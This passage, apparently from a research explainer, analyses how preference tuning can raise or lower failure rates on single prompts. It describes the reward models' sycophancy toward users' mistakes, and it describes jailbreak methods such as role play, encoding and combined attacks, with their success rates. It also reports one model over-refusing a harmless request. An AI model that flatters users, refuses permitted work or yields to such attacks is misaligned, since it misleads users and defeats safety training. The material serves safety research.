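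The same β also affects different prompts very differently. Dymetman calculates the β needed to reach 90% correct when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model starts at 50% correct, β has to be about 0.45. If it starts at 10% correct, β has to be about 0.23, because a β of about 0.45 would raise it to only 50%.

When rewards vary within a group, $M$ depends on the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ rather than the average reward. At small β, a few very highly rated responses can dominate that average. Suppose every good response scores 0.5, while 99% of the bad responses score 0.2 and the other 1% score 1.0, perhaps because they flatter the user. The average bad response scores 0.29 less than a good one. At β = 1, $M$ is 0.75 and tuning makes failures rarer. At β = 0.1, $M$ is 1.53 and tuning makes them more common. Shapira and colleagues give a theoretical counterexample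 in which stronger tuning similarly reverses the direction of the change.

### Does the reward predict the direction?

If the reward reliably identifies good responses, $M$ is below 1 and training helps. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves a result of this kind for GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, showing that the probability of success converges to a level above the reference model's. But that level may still be below one half. For example, a drop in a prompt's failure rate from 99% to 80% is consistent with the theorem, but the prompt still fails most of the time.

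Rewards learned from human preferences are less reliable. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a wrong belief or a challenge from the user. For each prompt, they generated 128 responses, half under instructions to agree with the user's mistake and half to correct it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

They then tested whether these scores predicted the effect of optimization, using best-of-N selection, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward models had favoured agreement and decreased on those where they had favoured correction. A model tuned with PPO was also more sycophantic than the corresponding supervised model.

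This is decent evidence that the reward predicts the direction of the change on a given prompt. It is weaker evidence for the exact size of $M$, because Shapira and colleagues sorted the prompts by average reward and mostly tested selection among samples, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### From sometimes failing to always or never failing

A small β magnifies reward differences between the good and bad groups of responses, just as it does between individual responses. If a prompt fails half the time and its bad responses score just 0.05 higher than its good ones, the failure probability rises to 62% at β = 0.1 and to 99.3% at β = 0.01. If the good responses had the same advantage instead, the failure probability would fall to 38% and 0.7%.

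Responses to a large set of prompts can therefore become much more predictable without changing the average failure rate. If bad responses have that small advantage on half the prompts and good responses have it on the other half, the average failure rate stays at 50% for any β. At β = 0.01, though, nearly every prompt fails either almost always or almost never.

The same arithmetic can turn failures that are rare across samples into failures that are rare across prompts. Suppose every prompt fails once in a thousand samples before training. On one prompt in a thousand, the bad responses score 0.1 higher than the good ones, and on all the others they score 0.1 lower. With β = 0.01, the first kind of prompt fails 95.7% of the time after training, and the second kind fails about once in 22 million samples. The overall failure rate only falls from 0.100% to 0.096%, but an attacker can now search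 for a prompt that fails almost every time.

Shapira and colleagues observe that tuning has almost no effect on sycophancy when the base model is already confident. This is true when $M$ is moderate, but in the last example $M$ is about 22,000 on the unlucky prompts, which is enough to overcome starting odds of 1 to 999.

Something similar happens in real training on maths problems. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on reworded maths problems for ten epochs (passes through the data). They estimated its error rate on each test problem from 100 sampled solutions. During training, the error rates fell on average but varied more across problems. This suggests that the model was becoming consistently right on many problems and consistently wrong on some of the others.

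This was supervised training, so the odds multiplier doesn't directly explain the result. Dang and colleagues think that large reasoning models may instead become overconfident in a similar way to a simple linear classifier. When a line can separate the training examples perfectly, gradient descent keeps increasing the classifier's weights, which pushes its predicted probabilities toward 0 or 1. The classifier can then assign a probability near 1 to the wrong class on new examples.

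Average performance can improve without this effect. Dang and colleagues lowered both the average error and its variance by averaging the weights of an early checkpoint and a late one. Changing the temperature lowered the variance but raised the average error.

### When sharpening alone repairs a prompt

One form of narrowing can repair a failing prompt even if the reward has nothing to do with harm. It raises the probability of every complete response to the same power, greater than 1, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The responses keep their order, and the most likely one becomes more likely. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) notes that this response's probability approaches 1 as the power grows. The repair is possible because the most likely single response can belong to the group of responses that is less likely overall.

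Suppose a model can respond to a prompt with 60 harmful wordings at 1% probability each, one stock refusal at 30%, and ten other refusals at 1% each. It fails 60% of the time. Squaring all the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the stock refusal to 92.8%, cuts the failure probability to about 6%, and lowers output entropy from 5.17 bits to 0.82. Narrowing repairs this prompt because the harmful probability is spread over many wordings, while most of the refusal probability is on one.

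Stock refusals of this kind are common. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) describes tuned models as answering some queries almost deterministically, for example with formulaic refusals that start by saying the speaker is an AI language model.

Narrowing can make failure more likely when the harmful answer is the stereotyped one. Suppose a model gives one standard harmful answer with probability 30%, ten other harmful answers at 1% each, and 60 different refusals at 1% each. It fails 40% of the time, which is below the one-half threshold for a failing prompt. Squaring these probabilities and renormalizing them raises the failure probability to about 94%. A request with one textbook answer and many possible reasons to decline could fit this pattern.

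For squaring, a simple rule gives the result. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by the chance that two independent samples are identical, and the inverse of that chance is an effective number of responses. If $N_{\text{bad}}$ and $N_{\text{good}}$ are the effective numbers within the two groups, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2 \times \frac{N_{\text{good}}}{N_{\text{bad}}}$$

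In the stock-refusal example, the effective number of responses is 60 for the bad group and about 1.8 for the good group. Squaring can repair a prompt that fails 60% of the time if the bad responses are more than 2.25 times as varied as the good ones. The threshold rises to 81 times at 90% failure and about 9,800 times at 99%. Mild sharpening is therefore much more likely to repair a borderline prompt than one that nearly always fails. If both groups are equally varied, squaring makes a failing prompt worse, raising a 60% failure rate to 69% and a 90% rate to 98.8%.

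This exception is consistent with the odds multiplier $M$. If raters' bias toward typical text squares the reference probabilities, $M$ is 0.044 in the stock-refusal example, well below the 0.67 needed for repair. Raters could therefore make the model safer on this prompt just by preferring familiar text.

Training can also have a similar effect before it reaches the optimum. In the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe, the stock refusal at 30% is reinforced 30 times as strongly as each harmful wording at 1% if they all earn the same above-average reward. But their model gives every outcome its own score. In a language model, reinforcing one of 60 harmful wordings that start with the same few words would also reinforce the others, so the refusal's real advantage could be smaller.

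### The same exception in maths problems

Sharpening can lower accuracy on some maths and science questions, where many routes lead to the right answer. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) studied power sampling, which sharpens the distribution over complete solutions without further training. They raised probabilities to the fourth power and took a majority vote over eight samples. This was less accurate than voting over ordinary samples in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

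Their explanation starts from a case in which three moderately likely solutions reach the correct answer, while the most likely solution reaches a wrong one. Suppose the three have probabilities of 20% each and the wrong one has 30%, with the rest spread thinly. The correct answer has a 60% majority, but raising each probability to the fourth power and renormalizing gives the wrong answer about 63%. This is the stock-refusal example with good and bad swapped.

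In a representative setting, sharpening raised the total probability of correct solutions, but it raised the probability of the most likely wrong answer even more. As a result, a vote over several samples could do worse even though each sample was more likely to be right.

Yang, Sun and Ma also found that sharpening by the same power affected some problems far more than others. Sharpening does little when the log-probabilities of a problem's solutions are similar, but it can give a single solution nearly all the probability when they differ widely. A developer who sharpens a model by the same power on every prompt would therefore struggle to predict which prompts will change from failing to safe or from safe to failing.

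According to *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026), the underlying cause is that sharpening complete responses makes different routes to the same answer compete with each other. The alternative is to add up the probabilities of all the routes to each answer, then sharpen the totals. Applied to refusals and harmful answers, this would square the odds of failure and raise the 60% prompt's failure rate to 69%. It would never repair a failing prompt, since squaring odds above 1 makes them larger.

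### Why a lower temperature can do the opposite

Lowering the temperature sharpens the distribution one token at a time, which differs from sharpening the distribution over complete answers. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) illustrates the difference with two-letter answers. The first letter is *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4. After *a*, the second letter is *a* 90% of the time, while after *b* both letters are equally likely. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers and renormalizing leaves a 21.3% chance of an answer that starts with *b*. Halving the temperature leaves a 30.8% chance, because it sharpens the first letter's probabilities without accounting for how uncertain the second letter is.

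For the stock-refusal prompt, this difference can determine whether harmful responses become more or less likely. Suppose all 60 harmful wordings open with the same word, such as "Sure", and all the refusals open with a different one. The first word then determines whether the response is harmful. At temperature 0.5, the chance of a harmful response rises from 60% to 69%, and under greedy decoding it rises to 100%. Squaring the probabilities of complete responses would instead have cut the chance from 60% to 6%.

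If each harmful wording instead began with a different word and the refusals still shared a first word, a temperature of 0.5 would cut the failure probability to 3.6%. Even with the same 71 responses at the same probabilities, the effect of a lower temperature depends on where the responses begin to differ.

### How far the formulas apply

The entropy split and the rule for squaring are exact for any set of probabilities. The odds multiplier, defined as the new odds of failure divided by the old odds, also exists for any pair of models. But calculating it from the reward assumes that training reaches the optimum, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues point out that developers rarely train models to convergence.

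Stopping training early can leave a prompt unrepaired even if the reward is right. For the first prompt in the table of four, the formula multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{-8}$. If training achieves only a quarter of that change in log-odds, the multiplier is $e^{-2}$ and the prompt still fails 55% of the time.

Dymetman uses a tiny model to illustrate the case of a network that can't represent the optimum. The model writes three tokens, and a sequence is valid if the first and last match. It chooses each token by looking only at the previous one, so it can't directly compare the last token with the first. Before training, about 35% of the reference model's sequences are valid. At β = 0.2, the formula predicts 98.8%.

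The trained model comes close to this figure, with 97% of its probability on three valid sequences that each repeat a single token. But the ideal target would spread its probability over nine valid sequences. With a weaker penalty, one sequence gets more than 99% of the probability. In this example, the formula predicts the failure rate well but the variety poorly.

The example also shows that narrowing and repair aren't always separate. This model can reach high validity only by giving up variety, because repeating a token is its only reliable way to make the ends match. Training may therefore remove bad answers from a network with limited capacity by narrowing its outputs. A large language model can refuse in many ways, so it doesn't face this obstacle, but it could face subtler ones.

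A further assumption is that training can choose the best distribution for each prompt separately. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that repairs one prompt also affects others. This can help if refusals spread to harmful requests outside the training set, but it can also raise $M$ on a prompt the developers never tested.

More preference data of the same kind would not necessarily help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* distinguishes distortions caused by limited data, which shrink as the dataset grows, from those caused by the objective, which persist. If raters consistently choose the bad answer to some prompt, collecting more of their choices only helps the reward model learn that preference more accurately.

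## Why training often fails to reverse a bad preference it is shown

Developers can put a failing prompt straight into the training data, with a good response marked as better than a bad one, so that the model doesn't have to generalize to anything new. But Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that if the bad response started out more probable than the good one, it usually stayed more probable after preference tuning. Their models are small and old, but the mathematics still applies to DPO, and later work has found more ways for DPO to fail on its own training pairs. Training can also fail, with RLHF as well as DPO, because the reference model itself complies with harmful requests or because the reward favours the bad response.

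### What perfect training would do

Take a prompt $x$ with a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred one $y_l$, and let $\alpha$ be the share of raters who prefer $y_w$. If training reached its optimum exactly, the tuned model's probabilities would satisfy

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

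This is the earlier formula for the ratio between two responses, with $\ln(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$ in place of the reward difference. The substitution relies on the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption in preference tuning, under which the log-odds of raters choosing one response over another equal the difference in reward.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer the better response and β is 0.1. The last factor is then $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. If the reference model gives the worse response 1,000 times the probability of the better one, the worse response is still about 17 times as likely after perfect training. If two thirds of raters prefer the better response, the factor is $2^{10}$, or 1,024, which is just enough to reverse the ranking.

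Perfect training can fail when raters disagree or the penalty is strong, but it should succeed on most pairs. Chen and colleagues checked this on AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset with several human votes on each pair. Four released models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Google's Gemma 7B IT, gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 40% to 42% of pairs. Perfect training would have reached 93% to 99% at the median of the five β values tried, but only 67% for Gemma at the least favourable value.

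Part of this gap comes from length, because longer texts have lower probabilities and raters usually prefer the longer response. After a correction for length, the four models scored 53% or 54%, still barely better than guessing. The formula therefore explains only a small part of the problem, and most of it must arise because real training stops far from the optimum.

### The loss that would correct a ranking

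DPO trains by reducing a loss on each pair. Write $c$ for the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the reference model makes the worse response than the better one. The loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} + c\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Before training, the tuned model is identical to the reference model, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.693, on every pair. The model ranks a pair correctly when the first term in the bracket is at least zero. It therefore corrects a wrongly ranked pair only when the loss on that pair falls to $-\ln\sigma(\beta c)$ or below, which is Chen and colleagues' theorem.

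At β = 0.1, the requirement looks like this:

| How strongly the reference model favours the worse response | $c$ | Loss needed to correct the ranking | Rater agreement needed under perfect training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times | 1 | 0.644 | 52% |
| 1,000 times | 6.9 | 0.406 | 67% |
| 5 × 10²¹ times | 50 | 0.007 | 99.3% |

The last row is less unusual than it looks. If both responses are 100 tokens long and the preferred one's tokens are on average 1.65 times less likely than the other's, $c$ is 50.

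The loss measures how far the ratio of the two responses' probabilities has moved since training began, regardless of where it started. Suppose training makes the better response 20 times more likely relative to the worse one on two different pairs. If the reference model favoured the worse response tenfold on the first pair, the better response is now twice as likely as the worse one. If it favoured the worse response a thousandfold on the second pair, the worse response is still 50 times as likely as the better one. At β = 0.1, the loss is 0.55 on both pairs, so a developer who watches only the loss can't tell that training reversed the preference on just the first.

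Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human preferences, and tracked how each model's ranking of about 1,000 training pairs changed. In the Pythia run that they describe in most detail, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time the loss on held-out data reached its minimum, when developers would normally stop training. Training had mostly widened the margin on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

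On the hardest pairs, training even strengthened the bad preference. One conversation about VPN services ends with the user planning to check a review site. Raters preferred a long paragraph of further advice to a curt "You're welcome." For this pair, $c$ was 457.6, and the loss at the usual stopping point averaged 3.05 over three runs. Any loss above 0.693 means that the response raters preferred has become less likely, relative to the other response, than it was before training. Training therefore widened the gap between them in at least one run.

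### A pair ranking and a sampled answer

The VPN example also shows why the ranking of two responses is limited evidence of how often a model fails on a prompt. A model that ranks "You're welcome" above one particular helpful paragraph hasn't necessarily learned to be curt, since it could write thousands of others. Suppose a model has 10,000 possible refusals that share 99% of the probability equally, and one harmful response with the other 1%. The harmful response is about 100 times as likely as any single refusal, so every pair is in the wrong order, yet the model refuses 99% of the time. If 10,000 harmful responses shared the 99% and a single refusal had the 1%, every pair would be in the right order, but the model would comply 99% of the time.

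The rankings are therefore only indirect evidence about failing prompts. If training barely changes the ratio of a good response's probability to a bad one's, it probably hasn't changed the odds of failure much either, unless it changed the probabilities of responses outside the pair.

Better ranking also does not guarantee better answers. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare 500 responses sampled from the tuned model with those of the reference model. Early in training, the tuned model's ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, its ranking accuracy kept rising while its win rate fell. Training a model until it correctly ranks the pairs it still gets wrong can therefore make its responses worse.

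The figure of 10% also depends on the data and the models. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, trained three newer models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on two other sets of pairs. On held-out pairs from the same sets, DPO raised ranking accuracy by 40% to 77% relative to the untuned models. Unless those models began below about 20% accuracy, DPO must have flipped more than a tenth of the wrong pairs. One of the sets matches right answers to exam questions with wrong ones, so $c$ is probably small and the preference is clear. DPO can evidently reverse a fair number of rankings when the starting errors are mild, but long, open-ended responses with a large $c$ are harder.

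### When both responses become less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of two responses, so it can fall while both become less likely. The lost probability goes to other responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it can teach the model the opposite of what was intended.

In their simplest experiment, Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement and takes a one-word answer. When they trained it to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell during training from 85% to as little as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. Training the same model to prefer "Yes" over "No" also made "Yes" less likely, but the probability went to harmless variants of "Yes".

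This happens because of how the network represents words. Each token has a vector, and DPO pushes the model's internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, including their negative meaning, and the subtraction cancels what they share. The remaining direction can point toward largely unrelated words, or toward words that mean the opposite.

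Two refusals to the same dangerous request are similar in this way. Suppose a model refuses politely 30% of the time, refuses bluntly 30% of the time and gives harmful answers the other 40%. Raters prefer the polite refusal to the blunt one. Training could cut the polite refusal to 10% and the blunt one to 1%, which leaves 89% for the harmful answers. At β = 0.1, the loss on the pair would still fall from 0.693 to 0.585.

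Something like this happened when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Its refusal rate on those requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. This is stronger evidence than the pair rankings about whether training repairs the prompts used in it, because the refusal rate measures the model's actual responses.

Razin and colleagues derived a score for how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses in a pair are. Removing the most similar pairs from the training data prevented the collapse in refusals, and worked better than the usual remedy of adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred response. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) changes the loss so that the probability of the preferred response cannot fall below a certain bound, though its theory covers only one pair per prompt.

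### When the network cannot fit the ratings

When training fails to learn a preference, more data may not help. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can reverse the raters' preference even with unlimited, accurate ratings and a perfect optimizer.

DPO treats β times the change in a response's log-probability as that response's implicit reward, and trains the network so that these rewards match the ratings as closely as possible. If the network could produce any set of probabilities, DPO and RLHF would have the same optimum. But a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so the true rewards usually lie outside what it can express, a problem statisticians call misspecification. DPO's optimum is then the closest match the network can express, and which match is closest depends on how often raters compared each pair.

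Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the problem with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. Each starts with a probability of one third, so the average reward is 1. The model has a single adjustable parameter, and moving it in one direction makes the middling response more likely and the best one less likely. The outcome at β = 1 depends entirely on the comparisons that raters happened to make:

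| What raters compared | Best response | Middling response | Worst response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| Only middling against worst | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% | 0.85 |
| Only best against middling | 50.6% | 18.6% | 30.7% | 1.20 |

In the second row, raters correctly prefer the middling response to the worst one. DPO makes the middling response more likely, but this makes the best response less likely because the same parameter controls both. RLHF with an accurate reward model could not lower the average reward in this way, since it can always stay at the reference model without penalty.

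The theory shows that this failure can happen but doesn't establish how often it does. A one-parameter model is far simpler than a network with billions of parameters, and the general analysis assumes a strong penalty that keeps the tuned model close to the reference. The practical evidence comes from a corrected method, AuxDPO, which gives each training response an extra variable to absorb the part of the ratings that the network can't express. When trained on exam questions from MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B went from 25.4% correct to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. When trained on general preference data, it reached 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO, and DPO lowered its accuracy on the law questions. AuxDPO's gains fit the theory, though the extra variables might also help for other reasons.

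### A reference model that complies

The KL penalty is meant to preserve what the model already does well, but on a harmful prompt it can also preserve the failure. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) argues that researchers have neglected the choice of reference model, even though RLHF and DPO both depend on it. The default reference is the model after supervised tuning. If that model would explain how to build a weapon, the penalty increases as the model being trained moves toward refusing.

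Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) point out in *Mission Impossible* that any harmful response with a positive probability in the reference model keeps a positive probability at the optimum, however low its reward. This matters little if that probability is one in a trillion, but it is a serious problem when the reference model complies with harmful requests most of the time, because the reward then has to offset large odds in favour of complying. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes related evidence from inside the network, where DPO seems to suppress or bypass harmful behaviour from pretraining without removing it.

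Su and colleagues propose to change the anchor on harmful prompts only. In their method, E-RLHF, the model in training sees the original request, but the reference model sees a safer version of it. The simplest version puts a sentence in front of the request that asks for a response in line with community guidelines and ethical standards. The penalty then pulls the tuned model toward what the reference model would say after that reminder:

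$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{safe}})\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the reference model complies with a harmful request 90% of the time, but only 20% of the time after the reminder, and the reward cuts the odds of a harmful response to a quarter. With the usual anchor, the odds go from 9 to 2.25, and the tuned model still complies 69% of the time. With the safer anchor they go from 0.25 to about 0.06, and it complies 6% of the time. The reward and β are the same in both cases. (For simplicity, this assumes that the reward shifts the odds equally under both versions of the prompt.)

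The change also lets DPO correct the ranking at a higher loss. If the reference model favours the harmful response by a factor of 1,000 on the plain request, and the refusal by the same factor after the reminder, then at β = 0.1 the loss starts at 1.61 and the ranking becomes correct once the loss falls to 1.10. With the usual anchor, the loss starts at 0.693 and would have to fall to 0.406.

Su and colleagues tested the DPO version on a public 7-billion-parameter class of chat model, using GPT-3.5 to pick out the harmful prompts in an ordinary preference dataset. They then measured how often harmful requests succeeded, both plainly worded and under ten kinds of jailbreak, with greedy decoding throughout:

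| | After supervised tuning | After DPO | After DPO with the safer anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain requests | 32.3% | 27.5% | 23.5% |
| HarmBench, average over all attacks | 44.5% | 42.0% | 37.0% |
| AdvBench, average over all attacks | 40.1% | 28.4% | 20.9% |
| MT-Bench, a helpfulness score | 6.3 | 6.8 | 6.6 |

Ordinary DPO helped little on HarmBench, where five of the eleven kinds of request succeeded more often after it than before. With the safer anchor, all eleven succeeded less often than after ordinary DPO. Even then, the model complied with almost a quarter of plain harmful requests, so the anchor is not the whole explanation. The test requests were also separate from the training data, so the results depend partly on how well the training carried over to new prompts.

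The effect of the safer anchor also depends on which prompts it applies to. When Su and colleagues added the reminder to every prompt in the preference data, including the harmless ones, safety got worse. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) pursues the same goal more simply, by applying a KL penalty only to harmless prompts, where departures from the old behaviour are mostly unnecessary refusals.

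Dropping the penalty doesn't help if training never comes across a good response. GRPO learns from differences in reward between several samples for the same prompt. If every sample is unsafe and earns the same reward, there is almost nothing to learn from. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* tracks this as advantage collapse. With eight samples per prompt, all eight are unsafe 43% of the time for a prompt that fails 90% of the time, 92% for one that fails 99% of the time, and 99% for one that fails 99.9% of the time. The prompts that most need correcting therefore provide the least signal. DPO avoids this problem because developers can write the good response themselves, but such a response is likely to have a large $c$.

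### Rewards that favour the bad answer

The obstacles above apply when the training signal favors the better response. Sometimes it favors the worse one, and more effective training then makes the model's responses to the prompt worse. Sycophancy is the best-studied case. For example, a user might ask whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and add that they think it does. The correct answer is no, but a rater may prefer a response that agrees with the user.

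Tuning makes agreement more common whenever the odds multiplier $M$ is above 1, according to the condition Shapira and colleagues derived. If $M$ is 2, tuning raises a 50% agreement rate to 67% and a 5% rate to 9.5%.

Across three public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, the average reward favoured agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, so greater size didn't help within that range. Challenging the model with "Are you sure?" produced slightly more bias towards agreement than suggesting a wrong answer.

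The measurement is confounded because the agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions. The two sets probably differ in tone as well as content, so the reward models may have been scoring an encouraging style. Companies also often use much larger reward models than these. The 30% to 40% figure is therefore a rough guide to public reward models on prompts built to contain a mistake, not a rate for deployed systems.

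The bias probably starts with the raters. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters in Anthropic's preference data were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, according to the same paper. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, since that person may share any misconception in the prompt.

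Agreeing responses can win most comparisons against corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of the agreeing responses beat a correction in 60% of comparisons, while the other 10% are so crude that they lose 99.9% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but the crude responses score so badly that its average reward is 0.33 lower than that of correction. Very weak tuning, where only the average reward matters, would then reduce agreement. At β = 0.1, though, the crude responses have little effect, and tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by about 52.

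Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops tuning from increasing sycophancy. When $\beta \ln M$ is positive, the correction subtracts it from the reward of every agreeing response, which makes the odds multiplier exactly 1. Tuning then leaves the rate of agreement unchanged, so a prompt on which the reference model agreed 90% of the time stays at 90%. Bringing it below one half would take a larger penalty. Either penalty also needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because users often only hint at what they believe. A model trained against a flawed detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

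If the problem is in the labels, developers can correct them. *BSO* (2026) describes SafeDPO, a method that swaps the preferred and rejected responses in every pair where raters preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, and adds a safety margin to the loss. Swapping corrects the labels, but the model may still favour the unsafe response, and DPO then has to reverse that ranking, which is difficult.

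A reward model can also be right about nearly every response and badly wrong about a few. The KL penalty may not stop training from making those few much more likely. Raising a one-in-a-million response to a probability of 1% adds only about 0.08 nats of divergence, which at β = 0.1 is a penalty of 0.008. The change still raises the training objective if the response scores more than about 0.8 above the average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves an extreme version of this. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not very rare, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model and being no more useful than it.

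The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined mostly looked light-tailed, which makes this extreme outcome unlikely for them. They also searched for token sequences that one of the reward models would overrate. If the language model used the best sequence they found 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by 0.026 and its divergence by over 13 nats. The added reward would outweigh the divergence penalty only at a β below about 0.002, and even then the language model could gain far more reward for the same divergence by choosing among its ordinary responses.

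## Why safety training misses prompts unlike those it saw

Developers can tune a model on only a tiny share of the prompts people will send it. The training objective doesn't include the other prompts, so whether an unseen prompt becomes safer, riskier or neither depends on how the model generalizes from its training data. Jailbreaks exploit this because a reworded request is a new prompt with its own failure probability.

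### How training on one prompt changes another

A network uses the same parameters for every prompt. Let $f(x)$ be the log-odds of a bad response to prompt $x$, and suppose a small training step pushes $f$ down on a training prompt $A$. The step moves the parameters by $-\eta\nabla f(A)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and the gradient $\nabla f(A)$ lists how strongly each parameter affects $f(A)$. To a first approximation, the log-odds on another prompt $B$ then change by

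$$\Delta f(B) \approx -\eta\,\nabla f(A)\cdot\nabla f(B) = s\,\Delta f(A), \qquad s = \frac{\nabla f(A)\cdot\nabla f(B)}{\lVert\nabla f(A)\rVert^2}$$

The overlap $s$ measures how much of the change carries over. Suppose both prompts fail 90% of the time, and training lowers the log-odds on $A$ by 5, which cuts its failure rate to 5.7%. If the overlap stays constant during training, $B$ ends up here:

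| Overlap $s$ | Failure rate on $B$ after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% |
| 0.4 | 55% |
| 0 | 90% |
| −0.2 | 96% |

In a real training run, the overlap changes from step to step, and nobody can measure it for every prompt in advance. The formula still shows why training on $A$ can repair $B$, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

The narrowing of outputs carries over to new prompts in the same way as refusal, but not necessarily to the same prompts. Much of what tuning teaches is style, such as a standard way to open a reply, which suits almost any prompt. So narrowing may well affect prompts that refusal training doesn't. If so, the model would answer an unfamiliar harmful request in much the same polished way every time.

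### Two explanations from 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed the best-known explanation of why jailbreaks work, which has two causes. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set the first two goals against the third. For example, it can include harmless-looking instructions about the form of the reply that leave little room for a refusal. The second, mismatched generalization, arises because pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training. A model can therefore understand requests in forms, such as an unusual encoding, in which it has never learned to refuse them.

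Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design attacks on GPT-4 and on Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model. They started from 32 harmful requests that the two companies had used in their own safety testing, and sampled at temperature 0. The table shows how often the models gave a harmful answer:

| Form of the request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3% | 0% |
| Inside a popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
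| Encoded | 34% | 38% |
| Under the best combination of attacks for that model | 94% | 84% |
| Under at least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

On a separate set of 317 requests, at least one of the three strongest attacks worked for 96% of them on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. The output entropy was zero on every prompt at temperature 0, yet each of the 32 requests had a version that produced a harmful answer.

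Evidence suggests that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack in the study failed on it. Claude even refused a harmless control request in the same format, so the training went somewhat too far. Yet it gave little protection against encoded requests.

Combining attacks can take a prompt further from the training data than any single attack does. On Claude, three simple attacks succeeded on 0, 5 and 12 of the 32 requests, while all three together succeeded on 21, so the combination worked on at least four requests where each attack alone had failed. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that attacks a model can resist one at a time may succeed together.

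A more capable model can have more failing prompts. GPT-4 could decode the encoded requests and gave harmful answers to 34% of them. The rate was 3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't decode them. Wei and colleagues conclude that scaling up won't solve the problem and that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

The evidence for the two causes is suggestive but indirect, because outsiders couldn't see what the companies had trained on. The best support comes from making small changes to the attacks. For example, one attack that restricted the form of the reply worked on 25% of requests to GPT-4, but reversing its instructions cut this to zero. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and the reasons for these failures as insufficiently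 understood.

Su and colleagues go further and argue that training cannot fully prevent jailbreaks. They split each prompt into a concept, the subject of the request, and a query, the wording around it. An attacker may change only the query. They assume that the concept alone determines which answers are possible, and that harmful answers remain possible after safety training. They prove from these assumptions that successful attacks exist. The proof depends heavily on the second assumption, but an answer that remains possible can still be extremely rare. The theorem also doesn't show how hard a successful attack would be to find.

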